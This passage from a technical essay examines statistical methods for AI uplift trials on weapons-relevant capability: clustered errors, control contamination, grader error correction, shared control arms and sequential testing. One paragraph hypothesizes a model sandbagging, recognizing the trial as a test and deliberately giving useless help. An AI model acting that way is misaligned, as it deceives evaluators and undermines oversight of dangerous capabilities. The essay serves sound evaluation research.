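| GEE, uncorrected | 0.01 |
| Mixed-effects model, uncorrected | 0.01 |
| Mixed-effects model, corrected | 0.04 |
| One average per cluster | 0.12 |
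| GEE, corrected | 0.15 |

The uncorrected methods fail because they rely on an estimate of how much clusters vary, and a few clusters give a poor estimate. With three clusters per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The variation between clusters is therefore a second nuisance parameter, alongside the baseline, and plugging in an estimate causes the same kind of error. With these six clusters, a two-sided 5% test that treats the estimated variance as exact rejects 12% of the time when there is no effect. The uncorrected GEE formula also makes the variance a third too small on average, because it divides by three in each arm, the number of clusters, instead of the two needed for an unbiased estimate. Together, the two errors raise the false positive rate to 18.5%, which matches the simulation.

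Student's t-distribution corrects for the uncertain variance when the cluster averages are roughly normal. The t-test is also a case of Cousins-Highland averaging, because averaging the Gaussian p-value over the posterior distribution of the variance, under the usual prior proportional to 1/σ², gives exactly the t-test's p-value. Averaging over the baseline reproduced Fisher's test in a similar way.

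No fixed number of clusters makes the uncorrected methods reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the most common cluster-robust method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavorable ones. In one extreme simulation, a single cluster contained half of the observations, and the false-alarm rate of a 5% test approached 50% with 201 clusters. A red team in which one person makes half the attempts has the same imbalance. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports that existing methods generally perform very poorly when either arm has few clusters, even if the other has many.

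Corrections reduce false alarms but also statistical power. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* considers cluster averages particularly suitable when there are very few clusters, partly because they need no correction. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, researchers have mostly tested the corrections on odds ratios. There is therefore little evidence about how well they work for ratios of success rates, which is another reason to prefer cluster averages for uplift.

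Hierarchical models jointly estimate the variation between people, tasks and other groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian framework of this kind for AI evaluations, and the Active Site researchers used a similar model to pool their five tasks. These models can handle unequal numbers of attempts and several sources of correlation. But with only a few people, the prior for the variation between them can largely determine the width of the interval, so the evaluator should report results under several priors.

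A permutation test avoids estimating the variation. The evaluator reassigns people to the arms in every way that the original randomization allowed, and counts how often the difference between arms is at least as large as the observed one. All of a person's attempts move together, so the test is valid however strongly they are correlated. If the evaluator randomized teams, they have to reassign whole teams.

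In a permutation test, the number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can be. Ten people split evenly between two arms allow 252 assignments, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 0.004. Six teams allow only 20, so the smallest is 0.05, even if each team makes thousands of attempts. The basic test checks only whether the model has any effect. To test a fivefold threshold on average scores, the evaluator could divide the treated scores by five before permuting. This assumes that the model multiplies everyone's score by the same amount, and it doesn't work when each result is a single pass or fail.

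### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When the baseline is a reference model, both models can attempt the same tasks. Hard tasks then tend to lower both scores, and comparing the models task by task removes much of this shared variation. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the results might be:

| | Reference model succeeds | Reference model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model succeeds | 30 | 12 |
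| New model fails | 3 | 55 |

The new model solves 42% of the tasks and the other solves 33%. If the evaluator treats these as results from two separate sets of tasks, the one-sided p-value is about 0.09. A paired test uses only the 15 tasks that one model solved and the other failed. The new model solved 12 of these. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to have solved each of the 15, and the chance of the new model solving at least 12 would be 0.018.

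Pairing helps less when the threshold ratio, R*, is high. To test R*, the evaluator compares the new model's score with R* times the reference score on each task. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference when R* is 1. When R* is 5, pairing reduces that variance by 19%, from 26 (1 + 25) to 21 (1 + 25 − 5) times the variance of one model's score. The reduction comes from the covariance between the scores. Fieller's method extends to paired scores by including the corresponding term, −2 × R × the covariance of the two averages, in the variance.

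An evaluator can also run each model many times on each task. Miller shows what this achieves by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts:

(variance between tasks + variance between answers / K) / n

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. Extra runs shrink only the second part. Suppose the success rate on each task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. With 1,000 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. With 20 tasks and 50 runs each, it is 6.6 points, and no number of further runs would bring it below 6.5.

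Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes its answers nearly deterministic, does not solve the problem either. In one of Miller's examples, it removes the variance between answers to the same task but triples the variance between tasks, because the model then always succeeds or always fails at each task.

Repeated runs are more useful in paired comparisons, where much of the variance between tasks has already cancelled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that most of the remaining variance usually came from variation between a model's answers to the same task. On a coding test with 164 tasks, the smallest significant difference was 11 percentage points without pairing or repeated runs, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. The improvement is largest when the models are similar, so it may be smaller in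 a comparison with a much older reference model.

Wang also notes an exception when the evaluator cares only about a specific set of tasks. Variation between tasks is then irrelevant, and repeated runs are enough. This would apply to a threshold that names one particular task, but most weapons thresholds describe a general ability, so the tasks in the test are only a sample of those that require it.

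Evaluators often ignore these correlations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60% too small. Standard errors that small would raise the false-alarm rate of a one-sided test from 5% to between 16 and 26%.

If the tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one pathogen, each group is a cluster. The evaluator can apply a clustered standard error to the paired differences or fit a mixed-effects model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a simple mixed-effects model uses one number for the variation between groups, which is only an approximation if some groups contain near-duplicates and others don't. The clustered standard error doesn't rely on this approximation,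 but it requires many groups.

### Ten people and 206 questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The study's 57 participants did very different amounts of work. Ten people without science degrees answered 206 written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most completed a single coding task.

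The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of success rates (the uplift ratio) is about 3.5. If the control accuracy is exactly 5%, the published interval corresponds to uplift ratios of 2.4 to 5.3.

The ten participants used LLMs on every other question. This is a sensible design for so few people because each person serves as their own control. Someone who is good at these questions raises the scores in both conditions, and so does steady improvement with practice. However, the order was fixed rather than random. Participants could also use what they had learned from an LLM on later questions without one, which would make the uplift look smaller.

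Alternating doesn't remove differences in how much people benefit. One person may check the LLM's answers carefully while another copies them, and either habit affects all of that person's answers with an LLM. The interval should allow for these differences and for the choice of questions. The paper doesn't describe the statistical model behind the interval, but it does describe a suitable one for its analysis of participants' written comments. That model allows for each person's general level, each person's response to LLMs and the differences between questions.

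The study lists two participants for most questions, which implies about 400 answers, or about 800 if there were two in each condition. By a rough calculation, treating these answers as independent would give an interval about as wide as the published one. The width therefore shows no sign of a large allowance for differences between people, though it doesn't settle which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.

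Suppose the interval reflects only chance variation in individual answers, and that people's odds ratios typically differ from the average by a factor of about two (a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale). If we then treat the ten people as the whole sample and use a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, the interval would widen to about 2.0 to 8.8. The study would still show that LLMs helped these people, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether the uplift was above or below a threshold.

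A simple check would use one number for each of the ten people, the difference between their scores with and without LLMs. If all ten did better with LLMs, a sign test would give a p-value of 1/1,024, because each person would have an even chance of improving if LLMs made no difference. The ten differences would also show how much the benefit varies from person to person. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to share participant-level data and to report the correlation within clusters, which would let readers calculate the design effect.

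## Correcting for errors that more participants do not remove

A larger trial reduces chance variation but does not correct a flaw in how the trial measures success. Physicists call these two problems statistical and systematic uncertainty. Sinervo (2003), in *Definition and Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics*, describes a Fermilab study in which researchers estimated that their sample held 1,344 background events, with a statistical uncertainty of 82 and a systematic uncertainty of 672. The systematic uncertainty came from assuming that two properties of the background events were unrelated. More data of the same kind would have reduced only the statistical uncertainty.

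Sinervo counts an uncertainty as statistical if a separate measurement can reduce it, regardless of what physicists usually call it. The control arm's sampling error is statistical by that rule, and the methods so far account for it, but they don't account for the error from a control arm that measures the wrong baseline.

### Controls who use AI

Suppose the true success rates are 10% without the model and 50% with it, but one in ten control participants secretly uses AI and does as well as the treated arm. The control arm's success rate becomes 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%, so the measured uplift is about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold.

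A large-sample test of R ≥ 5 at the 5% level should wrongly clear this model 5% of the time. With this contamination, it wrongly clears the model in about half of trials with 200 people per arm, about 80% with 500 and 97% with 1,000. The error rate rises with trial size because larger trials estimate the wrong ratio more precisely.

If a share c of the controls use AI, a true uplift of R shows up as

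R / (1 + c × (R − 1))

If a fraction c of the control group is contaminated, the measured ratio can never exceed 1/c, however helpful the model is. The evaluator can allow for contamination by lowering the threshold. To rule out a fivefold uplift with up to 10% contamination, the trial has to rule out a measured ratio of 3.6. To have 95% power when the model is harmless, the trial then needs 30 successes across both arms instead of 21. At a 10% baseline, that means about 150 people per arm instead of 105.

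The Active Site trial blocked its control group from using LLMs, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had used AI as fully as the treated arm, a true fivefold uplift would have been measured as 4.1-fold. The researchers found that excluding the four did not change any of their conclusions. But people may not admit to breaking the rules, and excluding those who do can introduce bias, since they may be unusually determined or stuck.

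### An internet that changes

Some search engines now show AI-written answers, so an "internet only" control group may also get help from AI. If those answers raise the control group's success rate from 10% to 20%, a model that brings users to 50% shows a 2.5-fold uplift instead of a fivefold one. Whether the lower figure is an error depends on which baseline the policy specifies.

Active Site blocked both chatbots and AI answers in search engines, but a firewall can't remove AI-written text from ordinary websites or undo what people learned from chatbots before the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift trials, and lists shifting user baselines among the recurring difficulties they described.

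An evaluator can measure part of this drift by adding a second control group. One control group would search with AI answers switched on and the other with them off, and the evaluator would report the uplift against each. The uncertainty from search-engine drift would then be statistical in Sinervo's sense, because recruiting more people into the added group would reduce it.

### Getting too little out of the model

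Weak elicitation lowers the treated arm's success rate. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with LLMs never uploaded an image for the models to analyze, and total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Suppose the control arm's success rate is 10%, and 40% of the treated arm stays at that rate because they barely use the model, while the rest reach 50%. The treated arm's overall rate is then 34%, so the measured uplift is 3.4-fold, even though it is fivefold for people who use the model properly.

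This is a bias only if real attackers would use the model better than the participants did, and Active Site's data are ambiguous on that. Participants who used LLMs more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so simply encouraging more use might not have helped. The researchers suspect that good results take more prompting skill than the participants had, and they caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

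A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognized the trial as a test and gave useless help to half of the participants, the treated group's success rate would fall from 50% to 30%. Success counts alone can't distinguish sandbagging from lower capability, and training participants to write better prompts might not fix it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that readers of model reports often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation.

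Contamination, AI in search engines and weak elicitation all lower the measured ratio, so their effects don't cancel out. This bias helps a developer who wants to show that the model is below the danger threshold.

### Mistakes in grading

Graders can fail good work or pass bad work. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of true successes that they pass, and f the false-positive rate, the share of true failures that they pass. If the true success rate is p, the rate they record is

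s × p + f × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this equation for grading by a language model, but it also applies to human graders. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, true rates of 5% and 25% are measured as 9.3% and 26.3%, so a fivefold uplift appears to be 2.8-fold.

False positives shrink the ratio, as extra points for trivial steps did earlier. Missed successes alone would lower both rates by a tenth and leave the ratio at 5. With true rates of 1% and 5%, the same graders would record a ratio of only 1.6, and 85% of the control arm's recorded successes would be mistakes. In the first example, the difference between the arms falls only from 20 percentage points to 17.

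An evaluator who knows s and f can recover the true rate:

p = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. A corrected ratio is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, f. With the same recorded rates, the corrected uplift in the example would be 3.7-fold if f were 3% and 8.6-fold if it were 7%. Checking the graders on 475 known failures would still leave roughly that much uncertainty, because the 95% margin of error on f would be about two percentage points.

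The correction can also backfire if graders treat the two arms differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, a third model, was much better at grading Qwen 2.5's answers:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead | 95% interval |
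|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer worse, and the separate correction left too much uncertainty to be useful. PPI++, another method that uses separate human labels for each model, correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

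The same thing could happen in a human trial, which Fiedler did not study, if AI-written protocols look more competent than they are. Suppose graders wrongly pass 10% of failed protocols in the treated arm and 5% in the control arm. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, the trial would show a 1.5-fold uplift even though the model had no effect. Hiding which arm a protocol came from doesn't prevent this, because the graders still see the polished writing. The evaluator needs to check the grading separately in each arm.

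### Testing with an imperfect judge

A hypothesis test can allow for the uncertainty in a judge's error rates. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's rate of bad outputs is below a fixed limit, L. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above L, so a Type I error means certifying an unsafe model. Here "positive" means that the judge flags an output as bad. The procedure is:

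1. People label a small set of outputs, and the judge grades the same set. Comparing the two gives estimates of s, the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and f, the share of good outputs that it flags.
2. Convert the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag outputs from a model exactly at the limit, L′ = s × L + f × (1 − L).
3. Let the judge grade a large set of n_J outputs.
4. Certify the model only if the judge flags a smaller share than

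L′ − z × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n_J + L² × s(1 − s)/n_bad + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n_good ]

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% test, and n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-labeled set. The first term under the root is the sampling error in the large set. The other two account for the uncertainty in s and f.

Suppose the limit is 25%, and people label 20 outputs as bad and 80 as good. The judge flags 18 of the bad ones and 4 of the good ones, so s is 90%, f is 5% and L′ is 26.3%. If the judge then grades 10,000 outputs, the cutoff is 22.1%, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 20.1%. If the evaluator had known s and f exactly, a corrected rate of up to 24.1% would have been enough. The small labeled set accounts for 97% of the variance, so grading another 10,000 outputs would hardly help.

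The Type I error control that Feng and colleagues describe as a finite-sample guarantee is only approximate when there are few labels, because their theorem bounds the error by the nominal level plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sizes of the three sets. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for very small sets or rare failures.

The formula also shares a weakness with the plug-in test. If the judge flags all 20 bad outputs, the estimate of s is 100% and its variance term is zero, so the cutoff rises to 25.7%. But 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 86%. A judge with that sensitivity would flag only 25.3% of the outputs from a model exactly at the limit, which is below the cutoff, so the test would usually certify that model. An exact confidence limit for s, which Feng and colleagues suggest as a future improvement, would avoid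 this.

The alternative is to ignore the judge and test the human labels directly. With 100 labels and a limit of 25%, that requires 17 or fewer bad outputs. For large samples, Feng and colleagues show that the judge gives more power only if

(s − f)² > [ L² × s(1 − s)/p + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

where p is the model's true rate of bad outputs. At p = 20%, the judge in the example passes easily, with 0.72 on the left and 0.38 on the right. At a false-positive rate above about 11%, the human labels alone would do better.

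The judge must be much more accurate when the behavior is rare. If the limit is 1%, the true rate is 0.5% and the sensitivity is still 90%, the judge needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2% or less. Otherwise its mistakes obscure the few real failures. For most dangerous behaviors, we would therefore put the effort into human labels unless the judge almost never produces a false positive.

The method compares one rate with a fixed limit, whereas an uplift trial compares two uncertain rates. If the graders' error rates are the same in both arms, the algebra for a threshold ratio is simple. A true uplift of exactly R* produces recorded rates that satisfy

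treated rate − R* × control rate = −(R* − 1) × f

The sensitivity drops out. With R* = 5 and f = 5%, the evaluator must test whether the left side is below −20 percentage points instead of below zero. Each point of error in f moves this boundary by four points, so the test's standard error must include four times the uncertainty in f.

### When no data show the size of the bias

Sometimes the evaluator can't check. Consider a hypothetical trial with 300 people per arm, in which 30 controls and 75 treated participants succeed. The measured ratio is 2.5. Nobody knows how many controls used AI, but the evaluator thinks that it was at most 20%. By the log-ratio method, the p-value against a fivefold uplift depends on the true share:

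| Controls who used AI | How a fivefold uplift would look | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 15% | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.30 |

The evaluator can average these p-values over a prior, as the Cousins-Highland method does. If every share from 0 to 20% is equally plausible, the average is 0.08. If plausibility is highest at 0% and falls steadily to zero at 20%, the average is 0.03. The choice of prior determines whether the trial rules out a fivefold uplift at the 5% level, and no data support either choice. Sinervo recommends checking for this kind of dependence on the prior.

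As with an uncertain baseline, the averaged error rate can be wrong when the true level of contamination is the same in every trial. If contamination were always 20%, the test with the declining prior would clear a model with a true fivefold uplift in about 40% of trials of this precision.

Taking the worst case over the stated range gives a p-value of 0.30, so the trial doesn't rule out a fivefold uplift. This method keeps the error rate at or below its nominal level as long as the true share is within the range, but choosing where the range ends takes as much judgment as choosing a prior. Worst cases also compound, so an evaluator who allows for every imaginable bias will never rule anything out. With 10% contamination and the grading errors above, true rates of 10% and 50% would appear as 16.9% and 47.5%, a ratio of 2.8 instead of 5.

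A third approach is to report how large the bias must be to reverse the conclusion. Here, the p-value reaches 0.05 if 11% of controls used AI. This approach requires no prior or range, and readers can compare the 11% with whatever evidence they have, such as the 5% of controls who admitted to using AI in the Active Site trial. Someone still has to judge whether 11% is plausible before making a decision.

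For a threshold decision, we would use the worst case over a range of contamination rates fixed before the trial, and also report the rate at which the decision would reverse. A developer who doesn't investigate contamination then has to accept a wide range, which makes it harder to show that the model is safe. If we used a prior instead, the developer could assume that contamination is rare.

### Error bars that are themselves uncertain

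Physicists often turn a range of possible bias into a standard deviation. Sinervo describes dividing the range's full width by 2, or by √12 if the bias is equally likely to be anywhere within it. For contamination between 0 and 20%, that gives 10 or 5.8 percentage points, so the standard deviation depends partly on the convention used.

*Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (Cowan, 2018) treats such an assigned error as an estimate with its own relative uncertainty, r. It models the estimated variance with a gamma distribution, which is equivalent to replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t-distribution with 1/(2r²) degrees of freedom. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (2025) also obtains a t-distribution, using a Bayesian average. If the bias is the only source of error, an r of 30% raises the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test from 1.645 to about 2.0 standard deviations, and an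 r of 50% raises it to 2.9.

The effect is larger for stronger claims. In 2021, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 standard deviations. Cowan (2021) calculated in *Effect of Systematic Uncertainty Estimation on the Muon g-2 Anomaly* that the significance would fall to 3.1 standard deviations if the theory's error bar were itself uncertain by 30%, and to 1.9 at 60%. Simply widening the error bar by the same percentages understates the drop, giving 3.6 and 3.1.

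Someone has to choose r, and when nobody has the expertise to do so, Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, recommend showing the result for a range of values. They also warn that the difference between two methods only partly reflects the real uncertainty. This applies to an evaluator who tries two elicitation methods and uses the difference as the error bar. In Cowan's model, an error bar based on just two estimates has an r of 71%.

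*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) raised the 2020 prediction by about five times the error that physicists had assigned to it. The new prediction agrees with the 2021 measurement. The change came mainly from calculating one contribution differently, not from more data of the same kind.

### When an average hides a disagreement

The older calculation of that contribution used particle-collider data. By 2025, results from different experiments disagreed so much that the physicists thought it impossible to combine them "in a meaningful way", so they adopted computer simulations of the underlying theory instead. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the 2020 value from collider data as 6,931 ± 40 and the 2025 value from simulations as 7,132 ± 61, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The usual weighted average of the two would be 6,991 ± 33. Its stated uncertainty is smaller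 than that of either value, but it lies outside both of their error bars.

Cowan's model handles such conflicts better than an ordinary average. In one example, four of five measurements are close to 10 and the fifth is 20. The ordinary average is 12.0 ± 0.63, and the error bar would be the same size if all five agreed. With an r of 20%, the average is 10.75 ± 0.78, so the outlier has less influence and the disagreement widens the error bar. But the model still gives one number with one error bar, which works better when errors are scattered around a common value than when two accounts are incompatible.

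The evaluator's advisers could have such a dispute about the contamination example. Suppose most think that the firewall worked and no controls used AI, while a few think that 20% of controls got around it with their own phones. Weighting these views at 90% and 10% gives an averaged p-value of 0.03, so the trial appears to rule out a fivefold uplift. But the p-value is 0.0003 under the majority view and 0.30 under the minority view, so the conclusion depends on which view is right.

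## Handling repeated tests and reporting the result

A developer rarely runs just one test. It may compare several models with the same control arm, graders may score each plan on dozens of measures, and the evaluator may check the results while the trial is still running. Each extra test adds another chance of error, and errors tend to be correlated across tests that share a control arm.

### One control arm for several models

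Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shared a control arm. Suppose a large trial does the same with several models, gives every arm the same number of people, and tests each model for uplift at the 5% level. None of the models helps. If the control arm does unusually badly by chance, every model looks better than it is:

| Control arm's result | Chance of a false alarm for each model |
|---|---|
| Equal to the true baseline | 1% |
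| One standard error too low | 9% |
| Two standard errors too low | 37% |

Because all the comparisons contain the control arm's error, they are correlated. The correlation is the control arm's share of the variance of each difference:

(1/n_C) / (1/n_T + 1/n_C) = 1/(1 + tau)

With equal arms, it is one half. False alarms then come in clusters:

| | Separate control arms | One shared control arm |
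|---|---|---|
| Two models, at least one false alarm | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| Two models, both false alarms | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Five models, at least one false alarm | 23% | 17% |
| Five models, all false alarms | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 640 |

*The use of complex clinical trials* (Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in medicine. Compared with separate control groups, a shared one reduces the chance of at least one false positive and raises the chance of several at once, but the expected number stays the same.

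The correlation is stronger when the evaluator tries to rule danger out, because the test multiplies the control arm's error by R*. At a baseline of 10% and a threshold of fivefold uplift, the control arm contributes 90% of the variance, so the correlation is 0.9. Here, a control arm that does unusually well by chance can make a dangerous model pass. If one model with exactly fivefold uplift passes by mistake, a second such model also passes about 64% of the time.

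A larger control arm reduces the error that all the comparisons share. Each control participant improves every comparison, so with k models the best ratio of control participants to participants assigned to each model is √k times the best ratio for one model.

Dunnett's correction, from 1955, raises the cutoff so that, when no model helps, the largest of the k correlated results exceeds it only 5% of the time. For two models and equal arms, the cutoff rises from 1.645 to 1.92 standard deviations, so each model is tested at the 2.8% level. The Bonferroni correction ignores the correlation and gives a slightly stricter level of 2.5%. The difference is also small in an example from *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* (2019), where two treatments share a control and the overall level is 15%. Each treatment is tested at 8.7% with Dunnett's correction and 7.5% with Bonferroni.

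Medical statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple tests. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that trials of distinct treatments should not have to make a correction. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* explains that the statisticians behind one group of COVID-19 trials made none because regulators decide on each drug separately. But the European regulators whose advice Nguyen and colleagues reviewed would not treat different doses of one drug as independent. Two models from the same family may be more like two doses of one drug than two different drugs, so tests of them may also need a correction.

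Whether to correct for multiple tests depends more on the claim being reported than on whether the tests are related. A developer who claims that one particular model is below the threshold needs a 5% error rate for that model. Someone who claims that at least one of five models gives uplift has had five chances of a false positive and should use Dunnett's correction.

Developers also keep releasing models, so they can't know the total number of tests in advance. *Online error rate control for platform trials* addresses this problem for medical trials that add new treatments over time. The simplest way to hold the total error rate at 5% is to halve the significance level with each test, starting at 2.5%. The fifth model is then tested at 0.16%. If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", the newest and probably most capable models need the strongest evidence to be called dangerous.

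### Reusing an old control arm

Recruiting new controls for every model is slow, so a developer may want to reuse old ones. The old and new participants should then be recruited the same way and have the same tasks, time limit and tools. Graders should also use the same rubric, since Deloitte's change of rubric alone lowered a measured uplift. An evaluator can avoid that problem by keeping the old participants' plans and having graders score them again, mixed in with the new ones. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure among the emerging solutions. Both would make it easier to tell whether two trials match.

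Even matched trials can have different baselines. If the true baseline typically shifts by δ between trials, the variance of an old control arm's rate, as an estimate of today's baseline, is

p(1 − p)/n + δ²

At a baseline of 10%, a shift of 3 percentage points makes 100 old controls worth 50 new ones, and a shift of 5 points makes them worth 26. With a 5-point shift, even an unlimited number of old controls would be worth only 36. A cruder discount, such as counting every old participant as half a person, sets no such limit, so a very large old control group can still outweigh a small new one.

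The evaluator has to estimate δ from earlier control arms, and two or three of them give a poor estimate. Recruiting a few new controls may not reveal even a large change in the baseline. Suppose 10 of 100 old controls succeeded and the true baseline has since doubled to 20%. Fisher's test comparing 20 new controls with the old ones would miss the change about 80% of the time.

US and European drug regulators prefer controls recruited at the same time as the treated patients. But if an AI policy sets its threshold by comparing the model with the tools of 2021 or 2023, a control arm from that year is arguably better because it measures the right baseline.

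### Many measures of success

Physicists who search for a new particle usually don't know its mass, so they look for an excess at many masses. At any one mass, chance produces an excess of three standard deviations or more about once in 740 searches. Across 100 independent masses, it produces at least one such excess 13% of the time. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and correct for it by calculating how often chance would produce an excess at least as large anywhere in the search.

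An uplift trial with many measures has the same problem. In the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues, experts scored each stage of a plan on five measures and the whole plan on up to four more. A biological attack with five stages would have 29 measures. If the Bonferroni correction covered all of them, each test would have a significance level of 0.17%.

This protects against false alarms but makes real uplift much harder to detect. An uplift that a one-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time on one measure would be detected only 33% of the time at a level of 0.17%. The Amazon rule also requires significance for both new and revised plans. If the two comparisons were independent and equally powerful, both would succeed only 11% of the time. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. A model with such results can't meet the rule on those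 measures, even though an attacker could use it only for the kind of work where it helps.

The same issue caused a public argument about OpenAI's 2024 study of biology experts and students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the study's use of a Bonferroni correction. He argued that the correction suits many unrelated tests with no clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He said a simple t-test on all the accuracy scores together would have been significant. Walsh (2024) describes the use of the correction as the core objection to the study.

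Averaging scores across tasks can give a test more power than testing each task separately. Suppose a model raises scores on five tasks by 1.2 standard errors each, and participants' scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. Each task alone gives a one-sided p-value of 0.12, or 0.58 after a Bonferroni correction, while the average over the five tasks gives 0.035. But an evaluator who switches to the average after seeing the separate results has added another test, so evaluators have to choose which test to use before they see the data.

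### Looking at the results early

Checking a trial as it runs creates extra tests too. Suppose equal arms recruit at the same pace and successes are rare. If the model has no effect, each new success is equally likely to come from either arm. An evaluator plans to stop at 18 successes, and there are several ways to test for uplift along the way:

| Design | Successes from the treated arm needed to reject | False alarms | Power to detect fivefold uplift | Average successes used if uplift is fivefold |
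|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 13 of 18 | 4.8% | 93% | 18 |
| Ordinary 5% test after every success | Whenever p is 0.05 or less | 9.9% | 95% | 8.9 |
| Two looks, strict first look | 9 of 9, or 13 of 18 | 4.9% | 93% | 16.3 |
| Two looks, easier first look | 8 of 9, or 14 of 18 | 3.0% | 85% | 13.1 |
| Always-valid test after every success | Varies | 3.0% | 78% | 11.5 |

Repeating the ordinary test doubles the false-alarm rate, and repeating it indefinitely would eventually raise a false alarm for any harmless model. The two-look designs are group-sequential: the evaluator fixes the looks and their cutoffs in advance. A strict cutoff at the first look reduces power very little, but the trial rarely ends early.

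An always-valid test keeps a running score that starts at 1. For a fivefold alternative, each treated success multiplies the score by 5/3, because a success comes from the treated group with probability 5/6 under fivefold uplift and 1/2 under no uplift. Each control success multiplies it by 1/3. If the model has no effect, the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score or stop at any time, or continue past 18 successes. This flexibility reduces power at a fixed trial size.

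To rule out a fivefold uplift, the evaluator reverses the fractions, so that each treated success multiplies the score by 0.6 and each control success multiplies it by 3. The Active Site trial had four treated successes and five control successes, so the score is 0.6⁴ × 3⁵ = 31. The trial would have ruled out a fivefold uplift even if someone had checked after every success.

Group-sequential designs suit human trials that recruit participants in waves, while always-valid tests suit automated runs whose results arrive continuously. *A multi-arm multi-stage platform design that allows pre-planned addition of arms* (2021) combines planned interim analyses with a shared control group, so a developer could add a new model partway through and still control the overall error rate.

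Retesting a model after it fails also gives it another chance to pass by luck. When the Amazon study found material uplift for radiological weapons, the company retrained the model, updated its content filter and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The changes may well have worked, but a model that stays exactly at its threshold has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three, so a developer should report every attempt.

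### Whether to use significance tests

Some researchers think uplift studies should not depend on hypothesis tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, one of the five people who had only the internet succeeded, compared with three of the five who also had ChatGPT. After two attempts, the counts were three and four. If only people whose samples contained proinsulin are counted, the numbers are two and three. The estimated uplift ratios are therefore 3, 1.3 and 1.5, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.26 even for the largest.

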